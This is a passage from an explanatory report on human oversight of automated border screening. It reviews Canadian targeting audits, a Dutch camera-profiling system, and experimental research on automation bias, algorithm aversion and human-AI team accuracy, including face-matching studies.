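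Manual selection was even less well documented. NSIRA could confirm from the documents that every active scenario served a purpose the Customs Act allows. But when an officer had picked a passenger from a flight list, NSIRA usually had nothing to check, because officers did not have to write down why they chose that flight or that name. A notebook policy required them to record their activities, but the procedures did not specify which steps to document.

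NSIRA reviewed 59 targets that had begun with manual selection and tried to work out why officers had picked those passengers. Canada restricts the use of PNR data to terrorism and serious transnational crime, and only 29 of the 59 targets clearly concerned either. Scenario files had a milder version of the same problem, as at least 28 did not explain why the suspected offence was serious enough to qualify. Most of the 59 targets contained information that reasonably supported an examination, but officers had found it in checks made after they picked the passenger, so it could not explain their choice.

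Officers can find something only on the passengers they chose to research, so the success rate of manual targeting has the same weakness as the search records from which a rule is learned.

The Canadian government accepted all five of NSIRA's recommendations. In its response, which NSIRA published, it promised to document the basis for each characteristic in a scenario and to work on collecting better data about who is affected. It also said it was satisfied that justifications existed and that the weakness was in the documentation. Nobody outside the agency could have verified from the records that those justifications existed, at least for the choices officers made manually.

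### Decisions at a distance

Several of Hall's interviewees had been front-line immigration or customs officers, and they felt they had less discretion at the centre. In her old job, one woman could offer a person the chance to leave the country instead of detaining them. Now she verified matches and handed them on. A senior processor said that junior colleagues "shouldn't actually be taking decisions at all". Another said that even senior processors only gave somebody else the material for a further decision.

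Hall argues that judging a match is itself an exercise of discretion, and the Mohammed Ali case supports her, because the processor's dismissal ended the matter. The former officers missed deciding what should happen to a person standing in front of them, but they could still dismiss a match. That power is easy to overlook because no one at the airport hears about a dismissal.

In 2016 work cited by Hall, Karine Côté-Boucher, who studied Canadian border officers, describes technology moving decisions away from officers at the border and curtailing their traditional discretion. Glouftsios and Leese draw on her work to describe a related gap between a centre that analyses data and the people who must act on the results with fragmentary information. A port officer who receives a target learns what the centre suspects, but not everything the analyst considered and rejected. The analyst, in turn,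 doesn't see the traveller's face when the officer asks the first question.

Officers at a roadside can ignore the alert. The Dutch military police, the Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, began using a camera system called Amigo-boras in August 2012 on motorways from Belgium and Germany. The law forbids them to stop every car and limits checks to six hours a day on any one motorway, so they have to choose which cars to stop. A camera photographs the front of each vehicle, and software compares the picture with risk profiles. If there is a match, an officer at a computer checks it and notifies a colleague near the border, who can stop the car or let it go.

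*Objectivity and accountability in migration control using risk assessment tools* (Dekkers, van der Woude and Koulish, 2018) reports on 800 hours of observation during 57 tours with these officers between October 2013 and March 2015. Of 330 recorded stops, only 10 followed an alert. Officers regularly waved flagged cars through, saying that the system picked out elderly people and families on holiday. When they did stop a flagged car, they often said they would have chosen it anyway.

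Very few stops depended on the cameras, but the 97 percent figure is not the share of alerts that officers rejected. The 330 forms covered only cars that officers stopped, not flagged cars that drove on, and the cameras were off during some of the checks. Dekkers and colleagues also didn't study the officer at the computer, who may have dismissed many matches before anyone at the roadside heard of them.

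The officers had good reason for their low opinion, because an alert told them little more than where a car was registered, which they could see for themselves. When the system was new, the defence ministry said that it picked out vehicles by type, colour, time of passing and possibly their combination with other vehicles (DutchNews.nl, *New border surveillance system in line with EU rules, says minister*, 2012). But officers and staff told the researchers that in practice the profiles relied on number plates. A profile named "Human trafficking in combination with Bulgarians" appeared in about three-quarters of the 3,282 entries in the force's data on profile use. The profiles also listed the age, sex and number of people in the car, but the camera could detect only the country of registration.

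It is unknown whether officers chose better on their own. They were confident that they did, because they could see the passengers and their behaviour as well as the plate. But Amigo-boras recorded only which vehicles it had flagged, and the results of stops went into a separate database. The entries had to be matched by hand, which the force had not done. The officers' freedom also had a drawback. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch border police go outside their remit* (2016) reported that Van der Woude had told a Dutch newspaper that officers sometimes searched cars for drugs, which was outside their remit.

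### Do data make these decisions less arbitrary?

One of Hall's interviewees, who works with the data, said that a democracy should not pay civil servants to make capricious or contradictory decisions, and that databases were ideal for preventing them. The interviewee gave the example of a frequent traveller whose passport may be a thick bundle of old booklets, with stamps from countries that record only arrivals or only departures. Even a trained officer would struggle to reconstruct the journeys from the stamps. A travel history on a screen makes it obvious when a supposed visitor has spent most of his time in the country.

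A rule also runs on every flight and treats identical bookings the same way. An officer choosing names from a flight list may be more suspicious on Monday than on Friday, or skip a flight because it lands during lunch.

The opposing argument is that human judgement remains but is harder to see. Someone decided that Bulgarian plates belonged in a trafficking profile, and someone relied on an opinion piece, but colleagues received both choices as the output of a system. Hall warns that data analysis can hide prejudice behind an appearance of objectivity. She is equally wary of official assurances that a human still decides, because the system has already determined which passengers the human looks at. Dekkers and colleagues add that accountability suffers because the Marechaussee could not readily tell whether a camera or an officer had selected a car, so an officer accused of choosing badly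 could blame the camera.

Consistency is a weak defence against this, because the problem with a profile based on number plates is that it treats every Bulgarian driver the same. The better argument for written rules is that outsiders can inspect them. NSIRA could criticise 11 scenarios because each had conditions and a file to compare them with, whereas an officer's mental model of a risky passenger left almost nothing to examine. This advantage doesn't extend to what reviewers do with the hits. If a processor clears a man because of what Afghans supposedly do and doesn't write that down, an inspector will find a well-documented rule and a hit, but no reason for the dismissal.

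No one has proven that rules select people more accurately than officers do. Canada did not track the random examinations that would have provided a baseline, and the Netherlands did not link its alerts to the results of its stops.

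## When do people accept wrong outputs or reject right ones?

People are more likely to accept a wrong output when the task is hard and they doubt their own ability. They tend to reject right outputs after watching the system make mistakes, or when they are sure they know better. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, because experimenters know which outputs are wrong when they plant the errors themselves, while border agencies rarely know. But few participants have been border officers or intelligence analysts.

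### Why people lean on a system too much or too little

Automation bias often starts when people save effort by checking the system's answer instead of the evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote in 1996 that automated outputs can become a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Horowitz and Kahn, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023).

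In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor a simulated cockpit, some of them with an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid missed more events that it failed to announce than students without it did. They also followed some of its wrong instructions, even though accurate gauges in front of them showed otherwise. An officer at a land crossing could make the same mistakes by waving a car through because its score is good, or searching one because of a bad score that the underlying records don't support.

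Saving effort is not a bias in itself. Someone who rechecks everything a good system does gains nothing from having it.

In experiments published in 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to use it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. Participants also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. One possible reason is that people expect a person to learn from a mistake and a program to repeat it. That expectation is reasonable for a fixed targeting rule, but it doesn't justify choosing a less accurate forecaster.

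What people know about a system also affects how they treat it. McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, review the main models of trust in automation. In the oldest of these, by Lee and See (2004), people judge a system by its record, by how well its method suits their task, and by what they think its designers intended. The processors in Hall's targeting centre judged their match score by its record, while the Dutch officers who ignored camera alerts objected more to how the system worked.

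In a later model by Hoff and Bashir (2015), people also differ in how much they trust machines before using them, and workload, risk and mood change their trust from one situation to the next. If so, the same officer could treat the same score differently at the start and end of a shift.

### An experiment with 9,000 people

Horowitz and Kahn studied how often people accept wrong outputs and reject right ones in a national security task. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. In Russia and China, they sampled only city dwellers.

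Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They practised five times, with immediate feedback, and then did ten timed rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from a "team member", either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. The instructions described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer after receiving it.

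Participants switched to the adviser's answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. This figure understates the influence of the advice, because people had no reason to switch when the adviser agreed with them. If right and wrong advice were equally common, as the design implies, the adviser disagreed in about half of these rounds, and participants switched in nearly half of those.

Describing the adviser as fully tested made people switch only slightly more often, by 1.7 percentage points for the AI and 1.6 for the human. Harder rounds had a larger effect, 3.5 points with AI advice and 4.1 with human advice. People switched most often on the advice of a fully tested human, but they preferred the AI when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect even an unfinished algorithm to be better than a half-trained person.

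Participants who did well in practice were less likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those with a perfect practice score changed their answers 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got every practice round wrong. The high scorers were also more selective, following a fully tested AI about 20 percent of the time and an unfinished one 16 percent. But they deferred to a fully tested human as often as everyone else did, about 24 percent of the time.

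The description of the algorithm's testing made little difference to participants whose general trust in AI was below the median, but those with more trust were considerably more likely to switch when the algorithm was described as fully tested.

The best-known result is about participants' prior knowledge of AI. The table shows how often Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model predicts people would change their answer after AI advice.

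| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (having heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, using AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On this interpretation, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know the most rely on it about as much as they should.

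The rise and fall in switching is clear, but the last part of that interpretation is harder to support. Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily an error. The correct amount of switching is not obvious either. On a two-way choice, advice that is right half the time is no more useful than a coin toss, so the ideal participant would have ignored it, but nobody had told participants how often it was right. There is also little data at the top of the knowledge scale, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants got both quiz questions fully right.

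The answers people changed provide better evidence. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with little background in AI were right in about 50 percent of the switches that Horowitz and Kahn could classify as good or bad, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most. At least among people who were poor at the task, those who knew more about AI seem to have been better at judging when to change their answers.

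### Would trained analysts behave the same way?

Horowitz and Kahn tested the public for several reasons. Earlier research suggests that the public often decides much as elites do unless there is a reason to expect otherwise, and Horowitz and Kahn saw none here. Fairly junior military staff, not senior officials, would do this kind of identification. Comparable groups of professionals would also have been hard to recruit in nine countries.

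The study's weak point is that its participants had almost no skill at the task. They got an average of 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would have produced 2.5, so they lost little by deferring to the advice. An experienced targeting officer knows what an ordinary booking looks like. If Horowitz and Kahn's result on practice scores carries over to her, she should defer less often, which protects her from bad advice but also makes her more likely to reject good advice.

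Training doesn't rule out automation bias, however. Horowitz and Kahn cite two accidents in 2003 in which the US Patriot missile system contributed to the deaths of three people on friendly aircraft. The crews were trained and were doing roughly the same task as in the experiment, but with live missiles. The system's automated identification failed, and the organisation's established practice was to default to the automated settings.

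Analysts also use the same system for months and learn from its mistakes, whereas participants had only a sentence about how much testing the adviser had undergone. Participants had 10 seconds, or 7 in the harder rounds, which made them more like an officer in a booth than an analyst with several databases to search.

An agency should also be careful about using the knowledge curve to plan training, because the curve compares different people at one moment and doesn't follow anyone as they learn. It doesn't show that a short course on AI would move staff from aversion to overconfidence. People who read about AI in the news may have differed from those who don't in many other ways. Horowitz and Kahn recommend testing people who work in national security, and testing other tasks.

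### Acting on an alert, and relaxing without one

A reviewer who trusts an alert system acts when it produces an alert and relaxes when it doesn't. Joachim Meyer suggested separating these two responses in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001). In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler call acting on an alert "compliance" and doing nothing when there is no alert "reliance", a narrower meaning of that word than the usual one. An officer complies by sending a flagged car to secondary examination, and relies on the system by waving an unflagged car through without further checks.

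It makes sense to act on an alert if alerts are usually right, and to relax without one if unflagged cases are usually harmless. These are separate questions, a point that Meyer developed in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. In the invented courier system, an alert is a very poor guide because only 1 in 112 is right, but the absence of an alert is a very good one because only 10 of the 989,911 unflagged travellers, or about 1 in 99,000, are couriers.

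In Meyer's 2001 experiment, participants partly adjusted to how informative the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones until the end. Worthless warnings were particularly hard to ignore when they were integrated with other information participants needed. This is a reason to be cautious about putting a compliance score in the middle of a traveller's record, where an officer can't read the record without seeing the score.

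Several experiments with simulated drones tested how false alerts and misses each affect operators. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had participants fly a drone and watch the ground while an automated monitor checked the drone's own systems for faults. One group had a perfect monitor and one had none. Two other groups had monitors that were right 60 percent of the time, one with a low threshold that caused false alerts and the other with a high threshold that caused misses. The researchers also recorded where participants looked.

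The results fitted Meyer's distinction. In similar drone experiments, false alerts were associated with poorer handling of real system faults, as one would expect if people stopped taking alerts seriously. Misses were associated with poorer performance on the other tasks, probably because people who couldn't count on the monitor to alert them kept checking the gauges themselves and had less attention left for the ground.

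Later work found that people's willingness to act on an alert and their willingness to relax without one were less independent. In the experiments in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), false alerts reduced both, while misses reduced only the willingness to relax. In another experiment, with aids that were right between 55 and 100 percent of the time, each type of error reduced both, though false alerts mainly reduced action on alerts and misses mainly reduced relaxation. People who see enough false alerts may conclude that the whole system is unreliable.

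False alerts don't always reduce trust. In a mine-detection experiment where a person and a machine both gave advice, the machine's false-alert rate did not affect how much participants trusted it.

Participants in a drone simulation see the faults that the monitor failed to report, but analysts rarely learn what a border system missed. False alerts are slightly easier to notice. After years of experience, analysts could therefore come to distrust the system's alerts while still trusting that no alert means no threat, even if its misses do far more damage.

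Analysts are partly right to lose faith in alerts. Each hit from the courier rule is probably false, but an analyst would be wrong to stop reading the hits for that reason, because a three-minute check can still be worthwhile at odds of 1 in 112. The experiments mostly measure whether people act on an alert, so it would be hard to tell an analyst who checks a hit carefully and dismisses it from one who dismisses it without reading it.

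### Workload, time pressure and having to answer for the decision

Busy people have less time to look for evidence against an output. In the aircraft experiment, people followed advice more often in the harder rounds, when they had less time and could see less of the aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn changed time and visibility together, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown. Participants may also have been getting tired, because the harder rounds always came last.

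High workload can also lead reviewers to reject correct alerts. Each alert takes work to investigate, so a reviewer with hundreds in the queue saves time by dismissing them. In a targeting centre, the quickest decision is often to clear the hit, so time pressure there could cause many of these errors. At an airport gate that opens automatically, the quickest option is to accept the match. Whether reviewers tend to wrongly accept or wrongly reject outputs depends on which choice takes less work, and this differs between systems that all have "a human in the loop".

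Whether accountability makes people more careful depends on what they are accountable for. In a 2000 follow-up to the cockpit experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would be accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These students showed less automation bias than the others. The researchers attributed missed events to fading attention. They thought students wrongly followed the aid's instructions because they failed to consider other information and believed the aid's judgement was better than their own.

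Border staff are often held accountable for something other than accuracy. Hall's processors, for example, had more to fear from mishandling a hit than from missing a suspect. If an agency required officers to explain each override, but never why they followed the system, it would instead push them towards accepting wrong outputs.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

A reviewer may follow a system only when it confirms what she already believed. Researchers call this selective adherence, as distinct from relying on a system too much or too little in general. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, whose work Horowitz and Kahn cite, tested it in the Netherlands. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

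Participants did not follow the algorithm's predictions more than the expert's. In a second study, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the test with Dutch civil servants and did not find selective adherence. The study took place soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped Dutch authorities wrongly accuse parents of childcare benefit fraud, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may be specific to that time. But officials may also differ from the public in a more lasting way, and one study is not enough to settle this.

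Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that Dutch police officers trusted AI recommendations more when they agreed with the officers' professional judgement.

Officers are sensible, up to a point, to trust a system more when it agrees with them. Suppose an officer is right 70 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, a system is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. When they agree, they are right 90 percent of the time. The system is still right 63 percent of the time when they disagree, so the officer should follow it then too. Trusting the system selectively becomes an error when she treats disagreement as proof that the system is wrong, or when her own judgement rests on a stereotype.

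### The European Commission's test of human oversight

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers would stop a discriminatory system. The experiment involved 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, came out in 2025.

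The team first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The team then trained two versions of a program to predict who would do well. The "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" version also used gender and nationality.

The professionals looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. One group decided without a program's help, a second saw grades from the fair program, and a third saw grades from the generic program. The instructions warned the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

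Participants chose the applicant the program preferred only about 55 percent of the time, even when its grades differed clearly. Agreement was no higher with the fair program than with the generic one. People would agree with the program this often if they copied it in one choice out of ten and ignored it in the rest, because choices made without it would still match about half the time. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following it every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

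Participants' distrust would have been more reasonable outside the laboratory, because the programs may have been considerably more accurate in the experiment than with real applicants. The programs were tested only on the 528 people they had been trained on.

Participants mostly ignored the generic program, but it still changed who they chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, even though 51 percent had said they preferred male applicants. With the generic program, which favoured men and Germans, participants' choices disadvantaged women and Italians. With the fair program, the gender difference disappeared but nationality bias remained.

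A program that changes only a few choices can still change which group is chosen more often, if those changes all favour the same group. Suppose that, given 100 pairs of one man and one woman, people choose the man 48 times, and a program switches 5 of the other 52 choices to the man. Men are now chosen 53 times, although 95 choices are the same as before. Similarly, an officer at a land crossing may be right that she mostly ignores the compliance score, but the score may still change which travellers she searches most.

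The experiment is weaker evidence for selective adherence than its conclusion suggests. Gaudeul and colleagues write that participants followed the generic program more often when it shared their preferences. But someone who favours Germans will often agree with a program that favours Germans even if she never looks at its grades. The team's own analysis found that the professionals' personal preferences influenced their choices about as much with the fair or generic program as with no program.

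The Commission's public summaries emphasise different parts of this. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Joint Research Centre's policy design group, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The group's January 2025 news article, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination*, emphasised that overseers were just as likely to follow a system that was not programmed for fairness as one that was. Both statements are true, but someone who read only the first might expect a biased system to do little harm.

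In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals explained their decisions further. They saw themselves as representatives of their employer and were not inclined to challenge its guidelines, even if these conflicted with their own idea of fairness. They were more willing to accept AI support for trivial decisions than for important ones. They also complained that they never learned whether they or the program had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override it.

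### Which error is more likely at a border?

At a land crossing, accepting a wrong score seems a greater risk than rejecting a correct one. Officers have little time, can't easily check the score and seldom learn how their decisions turned out. A low-risk score is especially easy to accept, because it means less work and nobody will examine the car.

In a targeting centre, analysts have more time, more experience and a long history of false alerts, so they are more likely to reject a correct hit. They may also be too relaxed about passengers the system didn't flag, although Canadian officers who pick names from flight lists by hand don't rely on it entirely. These are predictions from experiments on other tasks, and nobody has counted the two errors in either setting.

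Researchers also disagree about what affects trust. McGrath and colleagues describe a 2011 analysis of earlier studies in which Hancock and colleagues found that people's trust in robots depended mainly on the robot and very little on the user or the surroundings. In a 2021 analysis of trust in AI, Kaplan and colleagues found that the user's expertise and the level of risk mattered as well. The later result is probably the better guide to alert systems, because people may judge software they can't watch differently from a robot they can.

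Some of the disagreement about automation bias arises because people are judged against different standards. Suppose an officer defers to a system in 60 percent of the cases where she disagrees with it, and would defer to a colleague just as often. By Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's test, she shows no automation bias because she treats the system and the colleague alike. Judged by the system's accuracy, however, she defers far too often if it is right in only 30 percent of those cases, and not often enough if it is right in 90 percent.

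## Does a person with a system do better than either alone?

A person who works with a system usually does better than the same person alone, but often worse than the system alone. Doing better than both is called complementarity, and it requires the person to correct the system's mistakes without overturning too many of its correct answers.

### How good the officer has to be

In this invented example, an officer decides whether a traveller is the person in a passport photo. A face-matching system is right in 90 percent of cases and the officer in 80 percent. Their errors are independent, so the officer is no more likely than usual to be wrong when the system is wrong.

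| | Officer right | Officer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 72% | 18% |
| System wrong | 8% | 2% |

They disagree in 26 percent of cases. There are only two possible answers, so one of them must be right whenever they disagree, and in 18 of the 26 it is the system. The officer has the last word, and we assume that she keeps her answer whenever the system agrees with it. The team's accuracy is then

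0.72 + 0.18a + 0.08b

Here a is how often the analyst defers to the system when it is right and she is wrong, and b is how often she overrides it when it is wrong and she is right. If she settled every disagreement correctly, the team would reach its maximum accuracy of 98 percent. In the other 2 percent of cases both are wrong, so no disagreement prompts a second look.

The team does better than the system alone if the team's accuracy is above 0.90. If the analyst overrides half of the wrong outputs that she could correct (b = 0.5), she has to accept more than 78% of the right outputs that she disagrees with (a > 0.78). In general, because she disagrees with 18 right outputs for every 8 wrong ones, she has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to keep her own answer when they disagree and the system is wrong as when they disagree and it is right.

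An officer who can't tell who is right when she and the system disagree might as well toss a coin. If she does, a and b are both 0.5 and the team gets 85 percent, halfway between her score alone and the system's. That is five points better than she did without the system, but she would gain another five by never overriding it. An agency that only compared her results before and after it bought the system would call this a success, because that comparison leaves out how well the system does alone.

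An analyst who is less accurate than the system on average can still improve on it if she is more accurate in some cases and can recognise them. Suppose the system is right in 90 percent of cases, whether or not the analyst feels sure of her own judgement. She feels sure in half of the cases and is right in 95 percent of those, but in only 65 percent of the rest, so she averages 80 percent. If she overrides the system only when she is sure, the team gets 95 percent of the first half right and 90 percent of the second, or 92.5 percent overall.

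Shared weaknesses make it harder for the officer and the software to do better together than either does alone. An old or blurred photo, for example, can mislead both. If both were wrong in 8 percent of cases instead of 2, with their individual accuracies unchanged, the best possible team would be right in only 92 percent. To do better than either alone, the officer would also have to be more than six times as likely to keep their own answer when the two disagreed and the software was wrong as when they disagreed and it was right.

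### What the experiments found on average

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of human-AI teams with people alone and AI systems alone. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured all three. The paper converts their 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. For example, if participants' scores had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, an effect of −0.23 would be a loss of about 2 points.

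| Comparison | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, in tasks with a fixed set of answers | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
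| The same, in tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, the teams did much better than people alone but somewhat worse than whichever of the person or the system did better alone, as in the example of the officer who tosses a coin. The teams' gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 results concerned such tasks. Reviewing an alert is not a creative task anyway, because the analyst chooses from a fixed set of answers.

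Whether a person and a system together did better than either alone depended most on which of them was better at the task to begin with. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same interface and an equally accurate system for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the system alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and the two together 69 percent. In classifying birds, the system alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the two together 90 percent, close to the 95 percent that would be the best possible if their errors were independent.

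Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. The person's control over the final decision may also contribute. In more than 95 percent of the human–AI systems, the person had the final say, so she could keep her own answer whenever she hesitated. This habit does little harm if she is better than the system, and each well-chosen switch to the system's answer improves the result. If the system is better, the same habit makes her reject right answers. A border agency could therefore start with a pairing that outperforms either the officer or the system alone, then lose this advantage when it buys a better system, unless its officers also begin to defer more.

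Results differed enormously between experiments, and the factors the researchers examined explained only part of the variation. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its output made no significant difference. Comparing the combination with the better of the two alone is also a demanding test, because an agency can use only the better one if it knows which one that is. Where the law or safety rules out leaving the decision to a machine, it may matter only whether the person does better with the system than without it.

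### Is the average too pessimistic?

There was some reason for doubt even before newer data arrived. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies published in 2022 and 2023.

In September 2026, Berger, Burton and colleagues raised a more specific objection in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical study gave participants a single session of 30 cases, with no practice, and never told them which answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions with such feedback. People in the other experiments had little chance to learn when the system was better than they were.

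The average effect was −0.17 without feedback and 0.12 with it, and neither was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when people also saw an explanation of the AI's output, with averages of −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it. However, the 0.30 is based on only 24 results, and the true effect could be zero or slightly negative. No study had given feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the experiments with feedback may have done better for some other reason.

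If Berger and colleagues are right, a well-designed pairing of person and system could do better than the 2024 average. That average may still be a reasonable estimate for border work, because border staff seldom learn how their cases ended.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their 2024 analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The agents found 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). Leaving out the experiments with unusual results reduced this shortfall to −0.20.

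Only 54 of those experiments tested the AI alone, which the second comparison requires, and few resembled border screening. The result matters mainly because newer and more capable AI has not solved the problem. Teams did relatively better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but the experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Checking faces

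People are bad at comparing a stranger's face with a photo, though it feels easy. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested 30 officers at their own desks in the Sydney passport office. The officers compared each student who came to the desk with a photo of either that student or a similar-looking one. They wrongly rejected 6 percent of the valid photos and accepted 14 percent of the fraudulent ones.

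The test conditions favored the officers. The valid photos were only a few days old. The researchers chose each impostor from about 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real impostor can look for the passport of someone who resembles him. Half of the photos were fraudulent, so the officers had no reason to expect that everyone was genuine.

The officers had done the job for nearly nine years on average, but those with longer service were no more accurate. The officers scored 79 percent on a standard test with pairs of photos, about the same as the general public's 81 percent. Individual officers differed greatly. Some made no mistakes, and others were right less than 70 percent of the time on tests where guessing would produce 50 percent.

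Passport offices also use software to search for people who have applied before under another name. The software compares the new photo with a database and returns a short list of the most similar faces for an officer to review. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested students on lists of eight faces from a database of more than a million Australian passport photos. Half of the lists included the applicant. The students gave the right answer for only 45 percent of adult applicants and 39 percent of children.

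Passport officers who reviewed such lists as part of their job did no better than untrained participants. Seven specialist examiners, who spend much of their time on suspected fraud, scored 20 percentage points higher than both groups. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* later reported that seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, scored 76 percent on the same kind of test, compared with 69 percent for examiners and 46 percent for students.

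No person could search a million photos, so the software makes the officer's work possible. But the eight faces it selects are the ones hardest to tell apart from the applicant's. In an international benchmark, the same software put the right face among its top eight about 90 percent of the time. White and colleagues estimate that errors by the people reviewing the lists could cut the accuracy of the whole process to half of that measured in such benchmarks.

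### Seeing the system's answer first

A reviewer who has already seen "same person" on the screen finds it harder to judge the faces independently. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) describes a paper test with 12 pairs of faces, given to 376 volunteers in Maryland in May 2019. Some volunteers saw the pairs without labels. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or by another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one label and the rest saw the opposite, so the labels contained no information.

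| Label | Called the same person when they were the same | Called the same person when they were different |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The labels in the Maryland experiment hardly changed the volunteers' overall accuracy or sensitivity. They did shift the volunteers' criterion, so that people required less similarity to judge two faces a match after "same person" than after "different people". Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, had also found that people made more errors on wrongly labelled pairs, and suspected that the labels distracted them from the faces. The Maryland sensitivity result suggests instead that people look at the faces as well as before but interpret what they see differently.

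Volunteers accepted 25 percent of impostors when the faces were wrongly labeled "same person", up from 19 percent. The label therefore weakened the human check in the cases where the system had failed, making the person more likely to repeat the system's error. Labels attributed to a computer and labels attributed to a person had almost the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than a computer's.

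The effect seems stronger when faces are hard to see. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022), volunteers relied more on the algorithm's decision when the faces were masked. Confidence scores can have the same effect as labels. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a suspect's face with three candidates supposedly returned by a search. They thought the candidate with the highest confidence score looked most like the suspect, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

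### Face-matching teams that fall short of the algorithm

People also follow the system too little to match its accuracy. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 adults in the United States viewed 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers truthfully told them that the system was right 92.3 percent of the time.

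Participants' first answers were right 65.3 percent of the time, and their final answers were right 78.9 percent of the time. They would have scored 92.3 percent by copying the system. More viewing time hardly narrowed the gap, with final scores of 77.6 percent after 2 seconds and 79.8 percent after 10.

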